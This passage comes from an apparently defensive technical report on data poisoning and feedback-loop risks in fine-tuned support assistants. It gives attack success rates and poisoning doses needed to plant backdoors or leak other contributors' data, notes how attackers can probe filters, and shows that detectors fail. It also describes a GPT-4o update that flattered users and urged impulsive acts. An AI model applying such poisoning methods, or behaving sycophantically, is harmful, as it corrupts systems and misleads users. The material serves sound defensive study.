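The training method can teach a model a false fact. When the researchers had access to the training data and paired the ordinary question directly with the false answer, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Someone who can only rate responses has a harder task, because they must get the model to apply what it learned in a contrived exchange to a normal one.

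Insecure code did carry over. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to shift a model between things it already does than to make it accept a new fact. The model had been trained on plenty of code with and without the security check. The reseller's aim is similar, since the retailer's assistant can already either waive a receipt or insist on one.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. In the false-news experiment, about 100 were enough for a measurable effect on the multiple-choice questions, and the success rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary examples. General ability barely changed in any of the experiments, so a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

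Hillel and colleagues call the results under DPO "comparable" to those under KTO. It's hard to agree, since the same data gave 51% to 65% under KTO and 11% under DPO. (Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but it is much lower either way.)

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness. When 10% of the training pairs were poisoned, two models trained with DPO learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a change in the relative probability of two answers. For example, it can double the probability of the attacker's answer from 0.1% to 0.2% and halve that of the normal answer from 60% to 30%. The attacker's answer is then four times as likely relative to the normal one,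 but the model will still almost never write it.

The paper's main claim is that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". The experiments support this for a coding habit in a small model and for choices between two given answers. They don't show that someone can, with little effort, plant a fact that comes up in ordinary conversation. The successful attacks used 100 or more poisoned ratings, and a limit on ratings per account could stop one person from supplying that many. "Persistent" means that the change is in the model's weights, not just in one chat. The experiments didn't test whether the change survives later training on clean feedback.

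### Feedback attacks on code assistants

People abused feedback systems before chatbots became popular. *Attacks against machine learning* describes "feedback weaponization", in which people use these systems to get harmless content classified as abusive, for example to hurt a competitor or take revenge.

*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code assistants, which can learn from the suggestions programmers accept and the corrections they make. A correction gives an attacker much more power than a thumbs-up, because the attacker writes the answer the model will copy. The researchers simulated a stream of corrections by splitting a public code collection into five batches and training a 350-million-parameter model on each in turn.

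Nine poisoned samples among 85,082 in the last batch were enough to plant backdoors that worked in 20.5% to 68.6% of tests, depending on the behaviour. The researchers then poisoned the first batch instead and trained on clean batches afterwards:

| Poisoned share of the first batch | Attack success after the first batch | After four clean batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 21.5% to 79.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90.8% to 98.9% | 0.1% to 2.9% |
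| 1% | 99.7% to 100% | 31.0% to 95.8% |

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoors can't persist under continual training holds only for the smaller doses. At 1%, two of the three backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean batches. An attacker with a small budget can also repeat the attack. When the researchers poisoned the fifth batch as well, even the weakest backdoors returned.

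The attacker can also see the result of each attempt. Sun and colleagues first submitted harmless corrections with unusual text, waited for the next version of the model, and checked which text had reached it. This showed them what the filters allowed. A company that retrains often on its users' feedback gives attackers more chances to learn this.

Standard detection methods failed much as the guardrail models did on agent traces. For one backdoor, a method that groups samples by the model's internal activity flagged 43.7% of the poisoned samples and 45.1% of the clean ones. The model in this study is far smaller than today's assistants, so the exact thresholds may not apply to them.

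### Flattery without an attacker

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company had finished releasing it on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

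The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in reinforcement learning. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

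Giving user ratings more weight can change which answer receives the higher total reward. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer one point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering answer half a point more. With equal weights, the frank answer wins by half a point. If the ratings count three times as much, the flattering answer wins by half a point, even though the underlying scores have not changed.

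An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more of the blame on ratings, saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post measures the effect of ratings separately from that of the other changes. The ratings probably contributed, but it isn't clear that they would have caused the problem alone.

The failure in testing is just as important for a company like the retailer. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials, so the test probably had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. The retailer could easily make the same mistake, since customers will give high scores to an assistant that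 grants every refund.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a model's own answers can carry a habit into its next version. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. The cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, not users' ratings. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as the rest.

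The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI found many examples of it in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded answers enter the training data and strengthen the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. This habit was easy to search for because of words like "goblin", but an assistant that gradually became too generous would leave no such obvious word in its answers.

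### Why users' feedback is worth keeping

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a good reason not to ignore users and let another model judge the answers, even though that might seem the safest response. They asked models to improve faulty answers, with and without written feedback, and measured how often the models fixed the fault. The researchers had introduced some of the faults deliberately, and others came from real conversations.

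| Source of the fault | Large model without feedback | Large model with feedback | Small model without feedback | Small model with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

Even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, helped. In a smaller test on deliberate errors, it raised the large model's rate to 89.7% and the small model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. Explanations helped much more, so a comment box may be more useful to the retailer than a pair of buttons, although it also lets an attacker write more.

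A judge model often failed to detect the improvement. In the real conversations where only the answer with feedback fixed the fault, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It tended to reward changes in style. A company that replaced user feedback with such a judge could lose the corrections it most needs from users.

The study gave models the feedback while they were revising an answer, so it doesn't show that training on users' feedback works equally well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't test this. The figures for real conversations are also uncertain because the automatic check of whether a model had fixed the fault agreed only weakly with a human's judgment.

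Some honest feedback should not change the model for everyone. The researchers used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of the cases as relevant to all users. Much of the rest concerned personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. The retailer would likewise need to distinguish a customer who says the returns policy is wrong from one who doesn't like it.

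### A simple model of the loop

Suppose the retailer trains a new assistant every quarter on fresh records, some of which contain its previous assistant's answers. A simple, illustrative model shows when a bad habit dies out and when it grows:

next q = m · [ (1 − f) · e + f · a · q ]

The bad pattern, such as refunds without a receipt, appears in a share q of the training data and a share e of the records from outside the loop. The assistant wrote a fraction f of the new data. The amplification a is how much more common the pattern is in the assistant's selected answers than in the data it learned from. Review misses a fraction m of the bad records.

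Ratings are one source of amplification. If customers like 20% of the lax answers and 10% of the strict ones, and the retailer trains only on liked answers, the share of lax answers roughly doubles as long as it is small, which gives a = 2.

If the product m · f · a is above 1, each generation of the assistant passes on more of the bad pattern than it received. With f = 0.6 and a = 2, the product is 1.08 if review misses 90% of the bad records and 0.6 if it misses half. The table assumes that both the first dataset and all later outside records contain the reseller's 0.2%.

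| Rounds of retraining | Bad share if review misses 90% | Bad share if review misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 0.29% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.72% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1.47% | 0.10% |

If the reseller stops after the first round, e falls to zero. With a multiplier of 1.08 per round, the bad share still more than doubles over ten rounds, because the assistant now supplies the bad examples itself. With a multiplier of 0.6, the share almost disappears.

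The formula is only an approximation for small shares. Removing rejected records shrinks the dataset, which slightly raises the share of the remaining bad records, and no share can exceed 100%. The least realistic assumption is that a is constant. In many of the backdoor experiments, a few more poisoned examples turned a backdoor that hardly worked into one that nearly always did. A habit could therefore remain invisible for several rounds and then become common within a single round.

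Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, reach a more reassuring result by assuming that each round of training adds at most a fixed amount δ to a bias instead of multiplying it. In their model, if a fraction f of each round's new data comes from the model and the rest from people, the total bias can't exceed δ / (1 − f), however often the company retrains. At f = 0.6 the limit is 2.5δ, and at f = 0.9 it is 10δ.

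Whether a feedback loop amplifies an imbalance in the data depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a set of indistinguishable photographs that contains twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the most probable label calls everyone a nurse, which raises the share of nurse labels from two thirds to 100%, while one that picks labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at two thirds. Random selection was also much more stable in their experiments with generated text.

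The retailer's assistant could be at risk in the same way if it always gives the most probable answer. It would not reproduce the reseller's pattern for a product with many honest complaints, but it would waive the receipt every time for a new product whose recorded refunds are mostly planted.

### Weakening the loop

Limiting how many records or ratings one account can contribute makes it harder to raise e. But e doesn't appear in m · f · a, so having fewer planted conversations lowers the starting point without stopping a loop that is already growing. Limits on ratings can do more, because they also reduce the amplification a few very active users can cause. With a limit of five ratings per account, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings.

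The security site Securelist advises companies not to let a small group of users or internet addresses supply most of their training data. That limit is far too loose for language models, since a tenth of the ratings was enough to encourage insecure code. Even a strict limit can miss attacks. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts, each no more active than an honest one, could plant their weakest backdoors in a system with 100,000 users who share data. They suggest comparing feedback from unknown accounts with feedback from trusted ones. A limit also depends on provenance records that can link accounts run by the same person.

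If a company waits before training on rated answers, it has time to find out whether a popular answer was a good one, which lowers m. A retailer that waits three months before it trains on refund chats may discover that the same address has claimed twenty refunds. It can also use the later outcome instead of the immediate rating, which should lower a. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

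A delay of a few days would have been enough to expose the flattery in GPT-4o, but it took months to explain the goblins. The right delay therefore depends on how long it takes to notice a problem. The retailer also has to check that older records still match its returns policy.

Marking the assistant's answers as model-written lets the company measure f and reduce it. With m = 0.9 and a = 2, the loop shrinks only if f is below about 56%. Cutting f from 60% to 30% lowers the product m × a × f from 1.08 to 0.54. But the marks have to survive copying. If the retailer measures f at 60%, but staff have pasted the assistant's drafts into 30% of the replies it counts as human-written, the true f is 72% and the product is about 1.3. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers similarly worried about training a translation system on its own output and began to watermark its translations.

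In this model, the assistant's answers make the long-term problem worse only if m · a is above 1. If review and selection together remove more of the pattern than amplification adds, the answers end up cleaner than the outside records, so using less model-written data doesn't always help.

Finally, the retailer can save human-written conversations from before it introduced the assistant, adding some to every training set and keeping others only for tests. If a fraction g of each training set comes from checked records without the bad pattern, the growth factor becomes (1 − g) · m · f · a. Setting g to 10% lowers the factor from 1.08 to 0.97, which stops the runaway growth, but the bad share would still level off at about 2.3%. With g at 25%, the factor is 0.81 and the share levels off at about 0.28%.

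The retailer can use older test conversations to detect changes that recent ones would miss, since recent conversations may have drifted in the same direction as the assistant. For example, the retailer might find that the assistant now waives receipts in cases where staff used to ask for them. The retailer still has to check the reserve carefully, because the reseller's original 100 conversations were also human-written and took place before the assistant existed, so they could be in it.

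## Data pooled from many contributors

The retailer has so far trained its assistant on its own records. It could instead rent an assistant from a software vendor that trains one model on conversations from many businesses. The reseller could then influence the retailer's assistant by planting conversations at another of those businesses.

### Why vendors pool data

Few shops have enough good conversations to train a strong support model, but a vendor that serves many shops can pool their conversations. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an AI agent called Fin that resolves 2 million customer queries a week, according to VentureBeat. Intercom reports that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when Intercom replaced a general model from Anthropic with its own model. That gain helps explain why vendors want to try pooling, although it comes from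 a single customer that Intercom chose to mention, and the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from pooling.

According to Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, Intercom trains models on conversations between its AI agent, Fin, and the customers of businesses that use it, but not on conversations with human staff. The records usually include any help articles Fin looked up. Before training, Intercom removes details that identify people or businesses. It automatically excludes some of the businesses, including those on trial accounts or with data hosted in Europe or Australia, and lets the rest opt out.

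Freshworks, a competitor, offers both arrangements, training "Custom Models" on one customer's data and "Collaborative Models" on de-identified data from several. Atlassian, which makes the project-management tool Jira, has also moved towards pooling. Its *Data contribution FAQs* set August 17, 2026, as the date it would start using customers' data to improve its products for everyone. On the two cheapest plans, this includes the text of pages and comments unless the customer switches it off.

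### What changes in a pool

Suppose the vendor trains on 500 conversations from each of 200 shops. The reseller plants its 100 conversations at one small shop with careless staff. They make up 20% of that shop's records but only 0.1% of the pool, and the resulting model answers customers in all 200 shops. The retailer's checks on its own chats, however good, don't protect it from conversations planted at another shop.

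Pooling can also help, because other shops that sell the same product line and insist on receipts add conversations that contradict the planted ones.

Pooling also changes the risk to confidentiality. A model that repeats its training data is a problem in any company, but one trained on pooled data can repeat one firm's text to a competitor. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that an attacker can make such leaks worse by poisoning the training data.

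### Getting other people's questions out

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an attack on pooled fine-tuning data. The attacker contributes a few records, waits for the provider to train the model, and then tries to recover questions that other people contributed. The attacker sees only the text of the model's answers and doesn't know which base model the provider used.

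In each poisoned record, the prompt asks for a question on some topic, and the response is such a question. The attacker also contributes a record that pairs the same question with a normal answer. The model learns to respond to such prompts with questions like those in its training data, and some of its responses reproduce other contributors' questions.

The researchers compared two ways of contributing data. With direct submission, the attacker writes both the message and the reply in each record. In the hosted setting, the attacker only chats with the provider's assistant, which writes the replies, and the provider later trains on the logs. The hosted setting is closer to Fin's, where anyone who contacts a shop can add text to the data.

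The experiments used 5,040 ordinary records and 100 poisoned ones, so about 2% were poisoned. One dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2, contained mathematics problems, and the other, AceReason-1.1-SFT, contained mathematics and coding problems. After training, the researchers collected tens of thousands of answers, an average of 100 for each topic on a long list. The table shows how many of the other contributors' questions appeared almost word for word.

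| Data and model | No poisoning | Direct submission | Hosted chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 2.96% |
| Mathematics: Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 2.50% |
| Mathematics: Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 3.49% |
| Mathematics: Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 2.75% |
| Mathematics and coding: Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19% | 1.28% | 1.86% |
| Mathematics and coding: Llama-3.1-8B | 1.90% | 6.07% | 2.14% |
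| Mathematics and coding: Qwen2.5-14B | 1.84% | 2.59% | 2.76% |
| Mathematics and coding: Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21% | 5.53% | 1.87% |

In the worst case, the model leaked roughly 425 questions instead of 120. Poisoning increased the leak in every reported result, but sometimes only slightly. The paper also gives two figures, 2.77% and 3.18%, for what appears to be the same Llama experiment on mathematics, so the smallest differences mean little. Hosted chats raised the leak by 8% to 61% of its original level, a much weaker effect than the best results for direct submission.

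Fifty poisoned records were sometimes as effective as 100. With 50, the larger Qwen model revealed 8.84% of the mathematics questions, 3.71 times the rate without poisoning. Increasing the ordinary records from 2,500 to 10,000 while keeping 100 poisoned ones didn't weaken the attack. The share of questions the smaller Qwen model leaked rose from 6.79% to 7.51%, which is an increase from about 170 questions to about 750.

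### Quality tests and filters

Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the problem. Furukawa and Oprea measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct answers to new questions, and it changed by at most 0.01. They also scored how closely the models' answers matched the wording of reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score moved by less than one point in 13 of 16 comparisons. It fell by 2.3 to 2.9 points in the other three, two of which involved the models that leaked the most in the table. As with the poisoned agents, the vendor would have no clean model for comparison.

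The researchers then tried to find the 100 poisoned records among the 5,040 ordinary mathematics records. They used three anomaly detectors, which look for unusual text, and a language model that judged whether each record was relevant, responsive and safe. Each detector examined the questions, the answers, and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2%.

The results use F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall (R) is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so a perfect filter scores 1 and a filter that catches no poisoned records scores 0.

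| Filter | F1 on questions | F1 on answers | F1 on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the ten tests found no poisoned records. (Furukawa and Oprea write that most found none, but their table shows half.) The best result was an F1 of 0.378, with 36.9% precision and 38.8% recall. Out of 100 poisoned records, that filter would catch about 39 and miss 61. It would also flag about 66 harmless records. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered data, but the 61 missed records are more than the 50 that had been enough for a large leak.

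The language-model judge caught about 4% of the poisoned records, and only 1.7% of the records it rejected were poisoned. Deleting records at random would have done about as well. A poisoned record is a sensible request followed by a sensible mathematics problem, so it contains little that such a judge would reject.

The vendor might do better by counting repeated requests. When the attacker submitted directly, the requests covered only five topics, apparently in identical words for each. The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors, which also removed this clue. But an attacker who knew the vendor counted repeats could vary the wording.

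### How realistic is the attack?

The assumption that most favors the attacker is that the model learns to predict the questions as well as the answers, as it did in the main experiments. When Furukawa and Oprea trained on the answers alone, as is more usual, the smaller Qwen model's leak on mathematics fell from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% without poisoning. With answer-only training, poisoning slightly reduced the leak in one of the four tests. A vendor that trains only on replies therefore already has most of the protection against this particular attack. But the study didn't measure how well an attacker could recover the replies, which in a support log may contain the more valuable secrets, such as an unpublished fix for a faulty product.

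The type of data matters too. The mathematics questions averaged 64 tokens (words or fragments of words), and those in the other dataset 170. On a finance dataset averaging only 12 tokens, poisoning increased the leak for Llama and Mistral but reduced it for both Qwen models. Many support questions are also short, and a question about where a parcel is would be of no use to a competitor.

The attacker would also have trouble picking out the genuine questions from tens of thousands of the model's answers. The researchers recognised them by comparing the answers with the training data, which an attacker doesn't have. The vendor could make the attack harder still by limiting how many questions one user may ask, or by making its support assistant refuse requests unrelated to support.

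Some vendors' systems can't leak data this way. Zendesk, for example, says its shared models produce labels rather than text, so they can't reproduce a customer's message. Planted records could still teach such a model to give the wrong label to every customer who uses it.

Fin does write text, and Intercom trains models on its customers' data and deploys them in the product those customers use. This doesn't show that Fin leaks data. Doyle reports that an outside company tests Fin every quarter for problems that include exposing one customer's data to another. Intercom also removes names and addresses, which protects individuals but would not protect a confidential repair procedure that contains neither.

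### Sharing weights instead of text

An industry group could try to avoid these risks by keeping each member's records private. In federated learning, each member trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weight updates to a server, which averages them.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one malicious contributor can make a shared model memorise other contributors' secrets. In a simulation with ten participants, the nine honest ones held 100 invented secrets, such as identity numbers. The attacker knew the wording around each secret but not the secret itself. It trained its own copy of the model to assign low probability to other numbers in the same position, which made the shared model memorise the correct one.

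After the attack, the nine models reproduced between 83% and 100% of the secrets with probability above one half. Without it, none exceeded 7%. The average benchmark score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell only from 0.597 to 0.593.

Federated learning helps this attacker because each participant controls its own training. In a separate test, an attacker who could only contribute data to a normal training run still extracted up to 86% of the secrets. But this took about 100 poisoned records per secret, and using 500 or more made the attack weaker. Both versions of the attack require knowing the text that comes before a secret.

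### Separate models or adapters

The most direct remedy is to stop pooling and train a separate model for each customer. LoRA makes this practical, because the vendor needs only one base model and an add-on, called an adapter, for each customer. If a layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers (2 × 16 × 4,096) for that table instead of 16.8 million.

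A bad record, or its removal, then affects only one customer. *SEQR* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that keeps groups of data in separate adapters, gives users access only to the adapters they are permitted to use, and can quickly retrain an adapter when someone withdraws data. But the careless shop's adapter would still learn from data in which one record in five is planted.

The main drawback is that customers lose what they could have learned from one another. At Freshworks, a customer that opts out of Collaborative Models loses two features and may get worse results from others. Salesforce likewise warns that opting out of its shared training can limit a customer's benefits, though the customer can still use models trained solely on its own data. A small shop may not have enough conversations to train a useful adapter.

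The vendor also needs more computing and maintenance as the number of separate adapters grows, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). *LobRA* (Lin, Wang and Fu, 2025) reduces the resources needed by training many customers' adapters together on a shared base model. But sharing equipment can weaken the separation. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes attacks that recover other users' prompts from shared caches, the temporary memory that lets a server reuse earlier calculations.

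*Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) proposes a compromise in which all customers share a component trained on public data and each gets a private adapter of rank 1. Each adapter needs only 8,192 numbers for the same table of weights. Customers don't benefit from one another's private records, but those records can't leak through the shared component either.

Opting out is a weaker form of separation. Slack's *Privacy Principles* promise that customers who opt out will still benefit from its shared models, which means they will also still be exposed to whatever other customers put into those models. Opting out also doesn't necessarily undo earlier training. Intercom promises not to use a customer's data for further training, while Atlassian promises to retrain its models when a customer opts out, according to The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*. Retraining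 is a stronger promise but much more expensive to keep.

### Contribution limits

A vendor can also limit how much each customer contributes. In the example with 200 shops, a limit of 500 conversations per shop would stop a large chain from dominating the pool but would still allow the reseller's 100. A limit of 49 per shop would force the reseller to use at least three shops, but it would also shrink the pool from 100,000 conversations to 9,800.

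Atlassian uses a different kind of limit for part of its data. From searches and chats, it keeps only phrases and topics that occur frequently across many customers, such as "vacation policy". This is a good defence against both problems, since a secret known to one firm and a phrase planted at one firm should both be filtered out. However, the vendor learns nothing from rare cases, and the method doesn't work for whole conversations, which are nearly always unique.

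### Privacy-preserving training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, and M is the training process. For any set of possible results S, the guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. During training, the software limits how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise.

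The guarantee holds whatever the other records contain, so an attacker can't break it by poisoning them. But it covers only one record at a time. If a firm's confidential procedure appears in ten conversations, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε). With ε = 1, it rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Each additional record an attacker plants weakens the guarantee in the same way, so it does little to rule out 100 planted refunds changing the model's behaviour.

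In the experiments by Al Mamun and colleagues, differential privacy stopped the models from writing out the secrets, but the researchers still recovered them by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to different candidate numbers. This attack requires access to those probabilities, which a vendor can withhold. Adding enough noise to stop it made the models significantly less useful. In a support model, that much noise could also hide legitimate details that appear in only a few records, such as one shop's special returns rule for mattresses.

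## What approval review catches and misses

Separate adapters and contribution limits reduce the harm a planted record can do, but someone still has to decide whether a dataset may be used for training. Companies use "approval" to mean three different checks. An approver may sign off on a dataset after reading a written description of it, read a sample of its records, or rely on software that checks every record. A manager who hears that a dataset was approved often can't tell which check was done.

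### What each approver sees

The retailer's data team might submit a form describing 50,000 support conversations from the past year, without names and addresses, for training a support assistant. The approver checks who owns the data, what it is for and whether the company may use it. These checks can prevent serious mistakes, such as Scatter Lab's use of private messages without proper consent. But the form would be equally accurate whether or not the dataset included the reseller's 100 conversations, so no approver could discover them from the form.

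Someone who reads a sample sees actual conversations, but usually on a screen designed for comfortable reading, which may not show everything in the file. An email may contain white text on a white background, or a comment in its underlying code that the mail program doesn't display. Some characters are invisible. A review tool may also cut off long messages, or hide an agent's tool outputs behind a button that few reviewers click. The formatting script works on the stored text, so it can copy all of this into the training data, including text the reviewer never saw.

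Reviewers should therefore see the full, exact text that will go into training, with invisible characters marked. They also need the dates and account numbers that the script may have removed, so the retailer would have to show the original record next to the training text.

Software can check every record in full if the record fits within its input limit. But it measures only what its makers designed it to measure, and the person who signs off usually sees only a summary, such as a note that the software removed 312 conversations for abusive language. That summary is useful for judging abuse but doesn't cover refunds.

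Checklists have a similar weakness. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for health care, recommends looking for problems such as bias, harm and misinformation, and removing any sample with harmful content. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but the reseller's polite refund conversations would pass all of these checks. Removal also has a better alternative, since replacing bad replies worked much better than deleting them in the Optimus experiments.

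### The arithmetic of reading a sample

Suppose the retailer picks n of its N records at random and a reviewer reads them. Each planted record has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. If the reviewer recognises a planted record with probability d when reading it, the chance of catching any particular one is d · n/N, and the chance of missing it is 1 − d · n/N. To miss all k planted records, the reviewer has to miss each of them. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about:

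1 − (1 − d · n/N)^k

(The formula is approximate because a sample that already contains one planted record has slightly less room for the others. In a dataset of this size the difference is negligible.)

The table applies the formula to the retailer's 50,000 conversations, 100 of which are planted. The second and third columns are for a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations.

| Chance of recognising a planted conversation (d) | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of catching one |
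|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 2 | About 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1 | About 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.2 | About 14,800 |

A perfect reviewer reading a sample of 1,000 conversations would usually find at least one of the 100 planted ones, but the sample contains only two of them on average. If the reviewer deletes both and approves the rest of the data, the model still trains on 98 planted conversations, and several of the backdoor experiments needed only about 50.

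Catching one malicious conversation is valuable as a warning that there may be more. If the data team stops and searches for similar conversations, it could expose the whole scheme. But the natural reaction to one odd refund in 1,000 conversations is to treat it as a single bad record, in which case the discovery achieves almost nothing.

The 18% figure is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognising each planted conversation. The reseller wrote all 100 to the same plan, so a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with the first will probably see nothing wrong with the second. Suppose instead that one reviewer in ten would recognise every planted conversation and the other nine would recognise none. The average d is still 0.1, but the chance of catching any planted conversation falls to about 9%. In that case, adding a second reviewer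 with different experience would help more than giving the first reviewer a larger sample.

Selecting data before review also changes the chance of catching planted conversations. If the retailer keeps only 15,000 complaints and all 100 planted conversations are among them, reviewing a sample of 1,000 gives a 49% chance of catching at least one at d = 0.1. The selection makes planted conversations a larger share of the data, so they are easier to find if the review takes place afterwards.

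The retailer could have people read everything. At an illustrative two minutes per conversation, the sample of 1,000 takes 33 hours and the full 50,000 take about 1,670, or 42 working weeks for one person. A company that retrains on that much data every quarter would need more than three full-time reviewers. With d = 0.1, the reviewers would find ten of the 100 planted conversations and approve the other 90, and even with d = 0.5 they would approve 50.

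### How well people recognise poisoned data

Studies of human reviewers suggest that d depends heavily on the kind of attack. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) describes a study in which 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies inspected images. When the attack changed only the labels, for example by calling a cat a dog, the professionals found 91.67% of the poisoned samples. With some other attacks, they missed 85% or more. At d = 0.15, the retailer's sample of 1,000 would have a 26% chance of catching a planted conversation.

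The reseller's conversations are more like the attacks that people missed, because the customer's complaint and the employee's reply fit together. They contain no visible contradiction like the one between a picture and a wrong label.

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They did no better than guessing, even though the researchers had told them what backdoor triggers typically look like. Their task was easier than the retailer's in one respect, since they knew that every group contained exactly one poisoned image. Only one in 500 of the retailer's conversations is planted. However, tiny pixel changes have no close equivalent in text apart from hidden characters, so the result may understate how well reviewers can spot planted conversations.

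Code is closer to a company's records. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a test in which people reviewed training data where 5% of the examples contained a trigger. The reviewers knew about data poisoning in general but not about the methods used. They easily found the examples made with two cruder methods but couldn't tell the stealthy method's examples from normal code. Manual review is therefore worth having against a careless attacker but may give no protection against a careful one.

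None of these three studies measured how well people spot planted conversations in fine-tuning data for a language model, so the retailer shouldn't borrow a value of d from them, but it can estimate its own. A colleague could write 50 suspicious refund conversations, mix them into the review queue and count how many the reviewers report. If they report five, d is around 0.1, though with so few tests it could plausibly be between about 0.03 and 0.22. The colleague must keep a list of the 50 and remove them before training.

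The retailer could also compare results from the beginning and end of a shift, since a reviewer who reads about 499 ordinary conversations for each planted one is unlikely to stay equally alert throughout. The test should count false alarms too, because someone who flags a random 10% of conversations also has a d of 0.1, even though those flags don't help identify the planted ones.

### Quality filters for web data

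Software doesn't tire as human reviewers do, but its test results so far have been discouraging. Guardrail models caught at most about 70% of malicious agent traces, and the best anomaly detector found 39 of 100 poisoned records in pooled data. A company might also use the quality filters that developers use to clean web pages and public code before training base models, since many are freely available.

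In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four public sets of such filters, called curation pipelines, partly on the output of Poison Fountain. Opponents of AI can use this service to feed bad training data to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Its text and code look normal but often contain invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. The researchers collected 2,000 outputs in August 2026, checked 322 of them by hand, and found at least one such defect in 68%.

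The StarCoder2 pipeline for code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code samples the researchers had checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering, and 65.2% of those that passed were defective. Filtering barely changed the defect rate because the pipeline examines a program's form, not whether it works correctly, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code is syntactically valid.

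The three pipelines for text gave more varied results. The table shows the share of documents each one accepted.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM looks like an excellent defence until one compares the first row with the third. It rejected 99.9% of the poisoned text, but also 99.8% of the genuine technical documentation that the poisoned text resembles. Most of the rejections of Poison Fountain text came from a single rule that most words must contain a letter, which hits any document full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb even rejected real documentation more often than the fake kind. (Ordinary web pages did badly partly because only 28.1% of them were in English.)

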